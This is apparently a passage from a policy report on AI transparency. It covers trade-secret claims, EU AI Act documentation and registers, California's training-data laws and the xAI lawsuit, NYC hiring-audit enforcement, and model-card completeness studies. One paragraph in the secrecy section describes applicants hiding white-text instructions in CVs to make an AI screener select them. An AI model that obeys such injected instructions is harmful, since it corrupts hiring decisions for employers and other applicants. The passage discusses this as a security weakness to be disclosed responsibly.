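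Nobody registers trade secrets, so a company first decides for itself what counts as one, and a court reviews that decision only in a dispute. A collection can qualify even if every item in it is public, so a list of ordinary websites used for training might be a trade secret. A poor test result is a more doubtful case. A competitor couldn't build anything with the fact that the screener selected 21 of 150 women, but the provider might lose customers if it disclosed the result.

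OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in 2023 left out the model's architecture, size, hardware, computing power and training data, citing competition and safety. These are still among the facts that companies are most reluctant to publish, along with security weaknesses. Their reasons differ by field:

- Training data: competitors could collect the same sources, copyright owners could sue, and a licence may forbid the company to name its supplier.
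- Architecture and size: competitors could copy design choices or estimate what the model costs to run.
- Computing power: the figure gives away a company's budget and how fast it is expanding.
- Security weaknesses: attackers could use them before the company fixes them.

Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked NIST to drop types of algorithm, the number of parameters, and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose for training) from its planned templates. The CV screener's provider has another reason to withhold the tool's instructions and yes-or-no rule, because applicants who knew them could write their CVs to match.

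### The EU's confidentiality rule and documentation form

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it against cyberattacks and must delete it when they no longer need it. A provider still can't refuse a lawful request merely because the answer contains a trade secret.

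EU authorities may share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Even if the EU and South Korea used the same interchange format, the Korean ministry would have no automatic right to see the restricted parts of a European record.

The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* specifies who can get each piece of information. Companies that build on the model should receive their information without asking. Authorities receive theirs only through a request from the AI Office that states its legal basis and purpose. For some items, the form requires answers at two levels of precision. The table shows what each reader would get for a hypothetical model with 73 billion parameters.

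| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 73 billion | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Size of training data | 15 trillion tokens | 20 trillion tokens, after rounding | Not given |
| Training time | 80 days | 1–3 months | Not given |
| Calculations used in training | 6.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> | Not given |
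| Steps to detect bias in the data | Description | Description | Not given |

The fourth row has two possible answers because the form calls for an order of magnitude without specifying how to round. Rounding down gives 10<sup>24</sup>, well below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, while rounding to the nearest power of ten gives 10<sup>25</sup>, exactly that level. A less precise figure is useful only if readers can still answer the question they need it for.

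The form also gives the CV screener's provider too little information. The provider would learn in general terms where the model's data came from, such as web crawling or users. But the form doesn't require the model's maker to tell the provider which languages and regions the data cover or what steps it took to detect bias, or to give the provider a hash or other evidence of which model the screener uses. A national authority inspecting the screener could get all of this through the AI Office, so the provider should ask for it in its contract with the model's maker.

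### The public summary of training data

Providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, must also publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires different levels of detail depending on how the provider got the data:

- For publicly available datasets, it must name the large ones.
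- For data scraped from the web, it must describe its crawlers, the collection period and the types of source, and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000.
- For data licensed from rightsholders, it can give much less detail, because the rightsholders already know about the deal.
- For other private datasets, it must give names only if the datasets are publicly known.
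- For data from its own users, it gives minimal information. For synthetic data, it names any marketed models that generated the data.

Providers report the total amount of each type of data, such as text or images, in one of three very broad ranges and don't have to reveal the exact mixture. The Commission wanted copyright holders and others to be able to exercise their rights without learning exactly how a company selects its data. As a side effect, a company that licenses a collection of articles can reveal less about it than a company that scrapes the same articles.

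A small website may not appear in the summary even if the provider used its content. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer questions about particular domains. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the provider used a particular work. A provider that fills in the template incorrectly risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

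### California's redactions and the xAI lawsuit

SB 53 lets frontier developers redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls such provisions a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of lawsuits over trade secrets, though they may also weaken transparency. Developers decide what to redact, but a court could later check the unredacted version to see whether they had a good reason.

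AB 2013 has no redaction clause. It protects trade secrets only by asking for a "high-level summary" and allowing ranges for some figures. xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law took the company's trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak and was too vague. The next day, xAI published a summary that it said revealed no trade secrets.

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had described the industry in general terms without alleging that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. Its complaint also acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap. The free-speech argument came closer. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would succeed,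 but a temporary block required success to be likely. He was also not convinced that consumers could learn nothing useful about a model from its training data.

xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only the temporary block, so no court has yet finally decided whether AB 2013 is constitutional. But the March decision suggests that a company needs to identify the particular fact it wants to protect and explain what a competitor could do with it.

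### The case for secrecy

xAI's commercial argument is that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", in the words of its complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes. A company might spend less on finding and cleaning good data if competitors could copy its list of sources. On appeal, xAI added that even a partial list could tell them what to collect.

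Sokhansanj replies that OpenAI and Anthropic published their AB 2013 summaries without apparent difficulty. This is a good answer to the claim that any summary would be harmful, but the summaries are very general. According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships and users. Publishing this probably did OpenAI little harm, but publishing a list of its most useful datasets might do more. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. xAI could answer that the secret is its selection of data, which can qualify as a trade secret even if the individual works can't.

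The security argument is strongest for unfixed weaknesses. Suppose applicants can get the screener to select them by hiding instructions in white text in their CVs. Publishing the exact wording would help other applicants cheat. But if the provider told no one, employers wouldn't know to look for hidden text. Software companies often warn the people affected first and publish the details after a fix, and the screener's provider could do the same.

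Privacy is a good reason to withhold the 350 test CVs, but not the totals for men and women. Very small groups are an exception. If the test included only one applicant from an ethnic group, publishing "1 of 1 selected" could reveal that person's result.

Richards also argues that detailed records of training data could breach licences and lead to more lawsuits. The concern about licences is reasonable, but a record can describe a licensed dataset without naming the supplier. The risk of lawsuits is a weaker argument for legislators, because the EU's public summary is partly meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

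### The case against secrecy

Outsiders can't challenge a record if they can't see the evidence behind it. In a copyright case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, that it had used to train its AI. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found it "rather fanciful" that there were only nine. The judge's doubt doesn't prove that the disclosure was wrong, but the plaintiffs could question it in court, which readers of a company's public record usually can't do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* argues that AI companies shouldn't decide what the public learns about their systems.

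Authorities and independent auditors can check the evidence confidentially. This works if they do check it, but the EU lets the screener's provider assess its own product, and an authority may never ask for the documentation.

Secrecy can also prevent people from contesting decisions about them. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used their data, and that a mathematical formula wouldn't be enough. If the credit company claimed that the explanation contained trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much to disclose.

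A US federal judge considered a similar conflict in 2017 in Houston, where the school district could dismiss teachers over scores from a private company's secret algorithm. The teachers couldn't check whether their scores were right, and the judge let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He reasoned that the company could keep its algorithm secret, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores for dismissals. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. The ruling relied on constitutional limits on government, so it wouldn't directly help someone rejected by a private employer.

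In both cases, people needed to know how the system had reached a result about them. A rejected applicant would likewise need the screener's main criteria and the information it used from her CV. She wouldn't need the licensed model's architecture or a list of its training data, so the provider could usually answer her without revealing its most valuable secrets.

### Access to the CV screener's record

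These considerations suggest the following access rules for version 2.1. "On request" means that an authority with the legal power to see the information can ask for it.

| Field | Public | Employers | Auditors | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, version, purpose, limits, contact address | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Selection counts for men and women | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Results by ethnicity | Counts, except for very small groups | Same as public | Full | Full, where the law allows |
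| Test CVs | Description | Description | Full, on the provider's computers | On request |
| Decision on each test applicant | Withheld | Withheld | Full | On request |
| Instructions and yes-or-no rule | Main criteria | Main criteria and adjustable settings | Full | On request |
| Licensed model | Name | Name and version | Name, version and any hash from its maker | Same; the AI Office can ask the maker for more |
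| Unfixed security weaknesses | Withheld | How to guard against them | Full | On request |

Applicants would get the public version and any information about their own case to which the law entitles them.

The provider can't set these rules separately for each market, because anything published in one is available everywhere. For example, an employer in New York must publish the selection rates from its bias audit, so the provider can't keep those rates secret in Seoul. The jurisdiction that requires the most disclosure therefore determines the minimum that is public everywhere.

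Readers can also combine versions to work out a withheld figure. If the public record gave the overall result (61 of 350) and the result for men (40 of 200), anyone could subtract to get 21 of 150 for women. The invented model with 73 billion parameters has the same problem. The EU's form gives companies that build on it a range of 50 to 100 billion parameters but no figure for computing power. If the maker's Californian summary gave 15 trillion tokens, they could use a common rule of thumb:

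calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The answer is between 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is more precise than the figure national authorities receive on the form. Before releasing a new version of a record, the provider should check it against everything already public.

### What partial disclosure can achieve

Ranges work well for facts such as a model's size, where a reader rarely needs the exact figure, but badly for selection rates. If the provider rounded its rates to the nearest five percentage points, it would publish 20% for men and 15% for women. The true ratio could then be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.00, so an employer couldn't tell whether the screener met the four-fifths rule.

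Summaries of training data can help people decide what to ask next. For example, an illustrator who learns that a developer scraped a website in 2022 can check whether her drawings were there at the time. The summary alone won't prove that the developer used them, but it gives her a reason to ask the developer or talk to a lawyer.

Giving an auditor access can provide firmer evidence without making the data public. The auditor could run the screener on the provider's computers, count the results and sign a statement that version 2.1 selected 40 of 200 men and 21 of 150 women. Employers could then use the result without seeing any CVs. They would have to trust the auditor, whom the provider may be paying, so the statement should name the auditor and describe what the auditor was allowed to examine.

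The provider can also publish a hash of something it withholds, such as its yes-or-no rule, so that an auditor can check it later. But a hash doesn't protect a short or predictable value well. If the rule is a cut-off score from 0 to 100, anyone could calculate all 101 hashes and find the one that matches. The provider should add a long random string to the score before hashing it and give the string only to people who may see the score.

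One signature can cover several versions of a record. The provider adds a random string to each field, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. The public version omits the withheld values and their random strings but keeps the full list of hashes, so readers can check that the visible fields belong to the signed record. The SD-JWT standard already does this for digital credentials, for instance to let people prove their age without revealing their name.

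### Marking a withheld field

An empty field can mean that the provider didn't run a test, doesn't know the answer, considers the question irrelevant or is hiding a bad result. Some formats don't distinguish between these reasons. SPDX's "no assertion" value can mean that the author couldn't find out, didn't try or chose not to answer. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, has separate codes for information that is unknown, doesn't apply, was withheld by the patient or was masked for security or privacy reasons.

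A schema for AI records could require every field in the common core to contain either a value or one of a fixed list of reasons for its absence. For withheld fields, it could also require an explanation, as SB 53 does for redactions. In the public version of the CV screener's record, the yes-or-no rule might look like this:

```
"decision_rule": {
  "status": "withheld",
  "reason": "risk of manipulation",
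  "explanation": "Applicants could tailor their CVs to the rule.",
  "available_to": ["auditors", "authorities"],
  "review_on": "[date]",
  "hash": "[code]"
}
```

The schema should reject "withheld" for facts that readers can't do without, such as the product's name and version. It should also require a review date for each withheld fact, because the reason for withholding it may disappear. For example, a security weakness is much less sensitive once every customer has installed the fix.

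A profile of the NIST templates could introduce such markers by making a field compulsory and accepting a marker in place of its value.

A marker can itself reveal a secret. If "unfixed weaknesses: withheld" appeared only when there was a weakness, attackers would know there was one to find. The public version should therefore always mark that field as withheld, even when the provider knows of no weaknesses.

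## Entering systems in public registers

A public register collects the public versions of AI systems' records in one place, with the same fields for each. If the CV screener's provider published its record only on its own website, a rejected applicant would have to know where to look, and the screener would be hard to compare with other products. Most registers operating today cover software used by governments. The EU's register, which matters most for the screener, has no entries yet.

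### The EU database for high-risk systems

Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to register itself and its system before first selling the system in the EU, if the system's purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment. A public authority that uses such a system must also register its use. A town hall that screened applicants with a CV screener would therefore have to register its use, but a supermarket would not.

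The EU AI Act's *Annex VIII* sets out what the provider of a high-risk system has to enter and keep up to date:

- names and contact details of the provider, anyone filing on its behalf and its EU representative
- the product's trade name and any other reference needed to identify it
- its intended purpose, and the components and functions it supports
- a short description of the data it uses and how it works
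- whether it is on the market, in service, withdrawn or recalled
- details and a copy of any certificate from an outside body
- the EU countries where it is available
- a copy of the declaration that it conforms to EU law
- the instructions for use
- a web link to more information, if the provider wants to add one

None of these fields is for test results. The attached instructions for use must cover performance for particular groups where appropriate, so "21 of 150 women" might appear there. Someone comparing twenty hiring tools would have to open a separate document for each.

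The public part of the EU database must be easy to navigate and machine-readable, according to the European Commission's *Article 71* page. Only the Commission and market surveillance authorities can see entries for systems that providers are still testing in real-world conditions, unless the provider agrees to publish them. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, use national registers instead of the EU database, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database.

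A separate restricted section holds the entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Under the EU AI Act (2024), providers of these systems don't have to enter the description of data and logic, the certificate, the declaration of conformity or the instructions for use. A national authority can see only its own country's part of the section, according to the recital reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* page.

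Some products on the high-risk list are exempt from the high-risk rules because they pose no significant risk, for example when they only do preparatory work for a human decision. Providers decide whether their products qualify, but must still register exempt ones. The Commission wanted to drop this duty. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that Parliament and the Council kept it after the EU's data protection bodies objected. The final Omnibus did cut two fields from the form, so providers no longer have to list the countries where an exempt product is available or summarise why they consider it exempt. The public will see which exemption a provider claims but not its reasoning, although authorities can ask for the full assessment. The CV screener is unlikely to be exempt, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and judging applicants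 from their CVs is almost certainly profiling.

It is less clear when registration starts. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to December 2027, but not the section that contains Article 49. On a literal reading, providers have had to register since 2 August 2026. They can't, because the database doesn't exist yet. *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026) reports that the Commission now plans to open it in the second half of 2027. It seems more sensible to read the duty as starting when the rules that classify a system as high-risk apply. Those rules were postponed, so until then there is arguably nothing to register.

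The duty to register arises before a system's first sale, so it hardly matters for version 2.1 if the provider first sold it before August 2026. The next major version will probably need an entry, but many older products may never get one because of the grace period for systems already on the market. Tech Policy Press' *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warning that the timetable encourages companies to launch risky systems early. An employer searching the database in 2028 could find the newest hiring tools but miss the ones most of its competitors use.

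### The UK's transparency records

The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021. It consists of a template for describing software that public bodies use and a public collection of the completed records. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on an OECD website, reports that in 2025 the template became mandatory for central government departments and arm's-length bodies (public agencies that are partly independent of ministers). The collection held 125 records in April 2026.

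Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* page describes the template as a spreadsheet with two tiers. The first is a plain-language summary for the public. The second is for experts and covers the supplier, the reasons for using the tool, how people review its output, the models inside it, their data and performance, and the risks. It also has a field for the supplier's number in the national company register, so software can find every record involving that supplier even if departments spell its name differently. The government's website lists the records in machine-readable form, and the *Algorithmic transparency records* listing includes the version of the standard used for each one.

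The government kept its promise to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March of that year. The collection may still be incomplete, because departments identified the tools themselves and the promise didn't cover their associated agencies.

Estonia has translated and piloted the template. This is one of the few cases of two countries using the same form for public AI records, which a shared standard would require on a larger scale. *Designing transparency for government AI* says the pilot gave insights into using the standard elsewhere, but doesn't say how many records Estonia wrote or which fields it had to change.

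### The Dutch algorithm register

The Netherlands has many more entries. On 5 June 2026, the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 513 participating organisations and 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 descriptions the previous July. Only 41 were for high-risk AI systems, while 653 were for "impactful" algorithms and 757 for others, many of which are not AI in the usual sense. Anyone can download the descriptions as a spreadsheet. One entry describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first. The entry records that the tool is in use, that it counts as impactful and that the inspectorate has assessed its effect on privacy.

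Of the 342 municipalities on the dashboard, 196 are marked as having published something, 89 have joined without publishing anything and 57 have not joined. Amsterdam has 69 entries. Maastricht has none, although it has about 120,000 inhabitants and probably uses at least one algorithm worth describing. Small towns may have less to publish because they use fewer algorithms.

There is no general legal duty to register. A letter from the Dutch government (2025) explains that parliament asked it to consider one because MPs worried that the register was filling up too slowly. The association of Dutch municipalities has encouraged its members to register, but one of its directors, Andries Kok, said in Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* that he opposed making registration compulsory.

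The number of entries is also a poor measure of the number of algorithms. The tax authority reported 84 impactful algorithms to parliament. It had dealt with 39 of them, grouping some together, which produced 35 entries, according to another letter from the Dutch government. Conversely, if fifty towns buy the same product and each describes it, the register gains fifty entries.

### China's filings

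China's registers cover private companies and are mainly a tool for the authorities. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of launching the service. These include the type of algorithm, where the company uses it and the company's assessment of its own security. The public sees much less, typically the names of the algorithm, company and product, a filing number and a short description.

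Generative AI services for the public go through a stricter procedure before launch. The company has to test its model, and the technical rules call for a bank of at least 2,000 questions, many about forbidden political content. The authorities publish lists of approved services but not the test results. The lists included 346 services by the end of March 2025 and are certainly longer now. A company that builds a product on another company's approved model follows a simpler procedure and must show users the model's name and filing number.

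| Register | Who must register | Main fields | What the public sees | Download | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Providers of listed systems; public bodies that use high-risk ones | Identity, purpose, data and logic, status, instructions | All except restricted systems and most real-world tests | Law requires machine-readable data | None; not open yet |
| UK records | Central government and its agencies | Supplier, purpose, human review, models, data, risks | The record, minus sensitive details | Yes | 125 (April 2026) |
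| Dutch register | No general legal duty | Purpose, legal basis, human role, data, supplier | The full entry | Yes | 1,450 (June 2026) |
| Chinese filings | Companies whose public services could influence opinion | Algorithm, data, security assessment | Names, filing number, short description | Published lists | 346 generative AI services (March 2025) |

### Publication without a register in New York City

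Local Law 144 makes employers publish a summary of their hiring tool's bias audit on their own websites. No public body collects these summaries, so anyone who wants to know how many exist has to search employer by employer.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the largest such search, in which 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for an audit summary and for the notice that applicants should get. They found 18 summaries (5% of the employers) and 13 notices (3%).

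These low figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer has to publish a summary only if it uses a tool that the law covers, and the investigators couldn't see which employers did. If one in twenty employers used such a tool, 18 summaries would mean almost full compliance, but if half did, compliance would be about 9%.

Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide that a tool isn't covered. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. An employer could tell its recruiters to give the CV screener's suggestion the same weight as their own reading of the CV, conclude that the law doesn't apply, and publish nothing. An outsider can't distinguish this employer from one that uses no tool or one that is ignoring the law. *Null Compliance*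 takes its title from this problem.

The same freedom may also explain why nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. An employer whose audit showed the CV screener's ratio of 0.70 would have a strong reason to ask its lawyers whether it had to publish. Another possible explanation is that most hiring tools treat groups about equally.

Official checks have also been weak. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The audit found enforcement to be "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same number and found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144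 Explained* (2026). This is strong evidence that the department missed problems, though 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the whole city.

The department relied mostly on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years. The low number is unsurprising because an applicant who never got a notice wouldn't know that a tool had screened her. Complaints could also get lost, since three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department's files were incomplete and its reviews of bias audits inadequate. The department has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

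Since February 2025, Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements about how they use AI, but researchers found many of these hard to locate or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

A register would make published audits easy to find, but it wouldn't by itself solve the problem of employers who decide that the law doesn't apply to them. New York would also need something like the EU's rule for exempt products. Employers above a certain size could file a short statement each year saying that they use no hiring tool, use one that the law doesn't cover (with the reason), or use one that it does cover (with the audit attached). An empty entry would then be a violation that officials could easily spot. The reason is important, so the EU was wrong to drop that field.

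Self-reporting would still need checks. New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, and the 2026 edition was the longest so far. But state auditors have criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools (City & State New York, 2026).

### What people have used registers for

The best-documented uses of registers are checks for missing systems. In November 2024, the *Guardian* reported that no UK department had registered an AI system since the government announced that registration would be mandatory, although public bodies had signed dozens of AI contracts. The government published a batch of new records the next month. Also in 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or testing, and counted 433, of which only 5% were in the register.

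In both cases, the register was useful because someone had a second source to compare it with. Dutch members of parliament have also used the number of entries to press ministers, who have answered with timetables for each department.

Researchers have used registers to compare governments. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), written for GPAI, an international partnership on AI, compares what repositories run by governments, universities and civil society groups publish about each stage of a system's life. In 2022, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, used China's public filings and its instructions for companies to work out what the authorities were asking about training data and security.

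The Dutch government intended its register mainly for citizens, but says that public bodies, supervisors and researchers increasingly use it. It is much harder to find cases in which someone used an entry to challenge a decision about themselves. This may change when the EU database opens, because it will cover products that affect people's jobs and loans. But an applicant would first have to learn which product had screened her, and the database won't record a private employer's use of that product.

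### Matching the EU and Dutch registers

Suppose a Dutch town uses the CV screener to fill its own vacancies. Once the high-risk rules apply to the screener, the provider will have an entry for it in the EU database and the town will have one for its use. The town may also describe the tool in the Dutch register. Linking the two registers would let software find all these entries and work out which facts correspond.

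Shared identifiers for the company, the product and the version would solve the first part. The registers would also need a common definition of what one entry describes, because the EU provider's entry is about a product and the Dutch entry is about one organisation's use of it. Both registers would need to let software download entries with the date of the last change. Someone would also have to publish and maintain a list of which fields correspond. The table below is an attempt at such a list for the screener.

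| Fact | EU database | Dutch register | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | Provider's name, address and contact details | Supplier's name | Name only |
| Which product | Trade name and identifying reference | Name chosen by the town | Unreliable |
| Who uses it | Public authority's name and contact details | Organisation and contact details | Good |
| Purpose | Purpose intended by the provider | The town's goal and the effect on people | Partial |
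| Data and logic | One short description | Separate fields for data and technical design | Good, after splitting the text |
| Status | Whether the product is on the market, in service, withdrawn or recalled | Whether the town is developing it, using it or has stopped | Misleading |
| Impact assessments | Summaries of the findings on fundamental rights and privacy | Type of assessment and an explanation | Partial |
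| Human review | Only in the instructions for use | Own field | Needs a person to extract it |
| Legal basis for using it | No field | Own field | None |
| Declaration of conformity | Copy attached | No field | None |
| Selected: 40 of 200 men, 21 of 150 women | Perhaps in the instructions for use | No field; free text at best | None |

Only two of the eleven rows match well. The status fields are the most likely to cause serious errors because they look alike. If the provider stopped selling version 2.1 while the town kept using it, "withdrawn" and "in use" would both be correct, but software that treated the two fields as the same would report a contradiction or overwrite one value with the other.

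The product's name is a simpler problem but would cause more failures. The town might call its entry "Help with selecting applicants" and mention the screener only as a supplier's product, so software searching for "CV screener 2.1" would miss it.

Under Buckley and colleagues' federated plan, the Dutch register could safely copy the provider's name and the description of data and logic from the EU database, but the town would still have to write most of its entry. The provider knows what the product is for, but only the town knows why it bought the product and who checks the results, so the limited overlap isn't necessarily a flaw in either register.

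The two registers could be linked before a global identifier exists. When a public authority registers its use of a system in the EU database, it has to give the web address of the provider's entry. If the Dutch register had a field for the same address, the town could enter it there, and a rejected applicant could get from the town's description to the provider's instructions in one click. China's rule that products must show the filing number of the underlying model works similarly.

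She could not learn from a link whether the screener selects fewer women, because neither register has a field for it. Both registers would need a new field for the selection counts that the provider already keeps in its master record.

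## Checking whether the records are complete and useful

A system can have an entry in every register and still lack a record that answers its readers' questions. Anyone judging a record has four things to check:

- presence: whether there is a record for the exact version in use
- completeness: whether it contains the facts its readers need
- accuracy: whether those facts are true
- use: whether readers find the facts, understand them and make better decisions

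A record can pass a check for completeness and still be wrong. Even an accurate record may not be useful to employers, most of whom would never see a figure on page 40 of a PDF.

Chmielinski and colleagues want documentation to be comparable, legible, actionable (detailed enough to base a decision on) and robust (kept up to date), but they admit that these aims conflict. A fixed form makes products easier to compare but leaves out details specific to one product, and extra detail can make a record harder to read. So a longer record is not always better, although researchers often score records as if it were.

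### How many models have a record

Researchers can easily count model cards on Hugging Face because the site keeps each one in a file with a standard name. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) reports that 753,881 of the site's 2,305,649 models (about a third) had no card on 22 December 2025.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted 74,970 models in October 2022, of which 32,111 (43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so most of the undocumented ones had few users. Since then, the share of models with a card has risen to about 67%, but the number without one has grown from about 43,000 to more than 750,000.

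Bajcsy and Keyrouz found that 14 of these files contained a model's parameters instead of a card, apparently because someone had uploaded them by mistake. They also report that about two-thirds of all models lack the tag for the task the model performs. *AI Model Cards* (Mehraj, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 of the most downloaded or most liked models on Hugging Face and found that five had almost empty cards.

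Nobody can calculate a similar share for products like the CV screener, because there is no complete list of them.

### What the cards leave out

Liang and colleagues used software to search the 32,111 cards for keywords that indicated each section. Developers were much more likely to describe how they trained a model than how well it worked.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
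|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Many of the sections that did exist had little detail. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, discussed results. Developers usually gave one figure for the whole test set, so a reader couldn't tell whether a model worked less well for women.

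A model-building tool had inserted standard text in 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. This fits Lucaj and colleagues' conclusion, based on interviews, that developers mainly record what their tools can generate. Descriptions of limitations are harder to automate, and the share of cards that discussed limitations fell between 2020 and 2022.

Mehraj and colleagues took a smaller sample but read every card in full. In April 2025 they chose 90 popular models from Hugging Face, Kaggle, Nvidia and Google. Intended use was covered in 69 cards, though many explained how to run the model rather than what it was for. Only 39 described the training data, 38 gave limitations and 36 reported on performance. While 34 cards mentioned risks, only four described steps taken to reduce them. Google's researchers helped to invent the model card, but the cards for its seven Gemini models departed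 from Google's own template and contained less than those for its three Gemma models.

None of the 90 cards declared that the model complied with any regulation, which surprised Mehraj and colleagues. This is weak evidence of neglect because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began four months after they collected the cards, and the Act's declaration of conformity is for high-risk systems, not models.

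In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90% covered evaluation metrics, compared with 15% in the 2022 sample and 40% among the 90 popular models. The samples differ, and so do the counting rules. Mamirov and colleagues counted even a superficial mention, whereas Liang and colleagues looked for a section. A completeness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its counting rule.

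The Atlas's most useful finding for anyone designing a standard is how much section names vary. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different names across the 100 cards and the documentation of five leading models. Information about usage appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and even the licence under eight. A shared schema would replace the 97 names for usage with one, though it might not make anyone write more.

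### Scoring companies instead of cards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the developers of general-purpose models disclose. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the data, labour and computing power behind a company's main model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it and what effects it has. The scoring took four steps:

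1. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report covering every indicator.
2. For six important companies that didn't write one, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers collected public information themselves with help from an AI agent.
3. Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 answers separately. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion.
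4. Each company saw its scores and could correct or add to its answers, which raised the average by almost ten points.

The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about data, labour and computing power, where they averaged 9 points out of 34. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high test score comes from memorised answers.

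The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues conclude that earlier progress has reversed, but the scores aren't comparable because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. The list of companies also changed, and the number that wrote their own reports fell from 14 to seven. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

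The Atlas offers a much cheaper way to score documentation. Software searches the web for each item on a list, and three language models vote on whether the documentation covers it in detail, only mentions it or omits it. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The largest gaps concerned deception, where the models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points, and hallucinations, where they lost 124 of 200. However, some of the 50 are vision models, and deception is hardly relevant to a program that labels photographs.

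xAI scores about 80% in the Atlas but only 14% in the Index. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the weight to safety tests and serious risks, which large laboratories write about at length, and only 15% to data. But this weighting can't explain the whole gap. Without the Index's section on data, labour and computing power, xAI would score at most 14 of the remaining 66 points, or 21%. The rest of the gap must come from stricter criteria in the Index, differences between the xAI models each group scored, or mistakes by the software.

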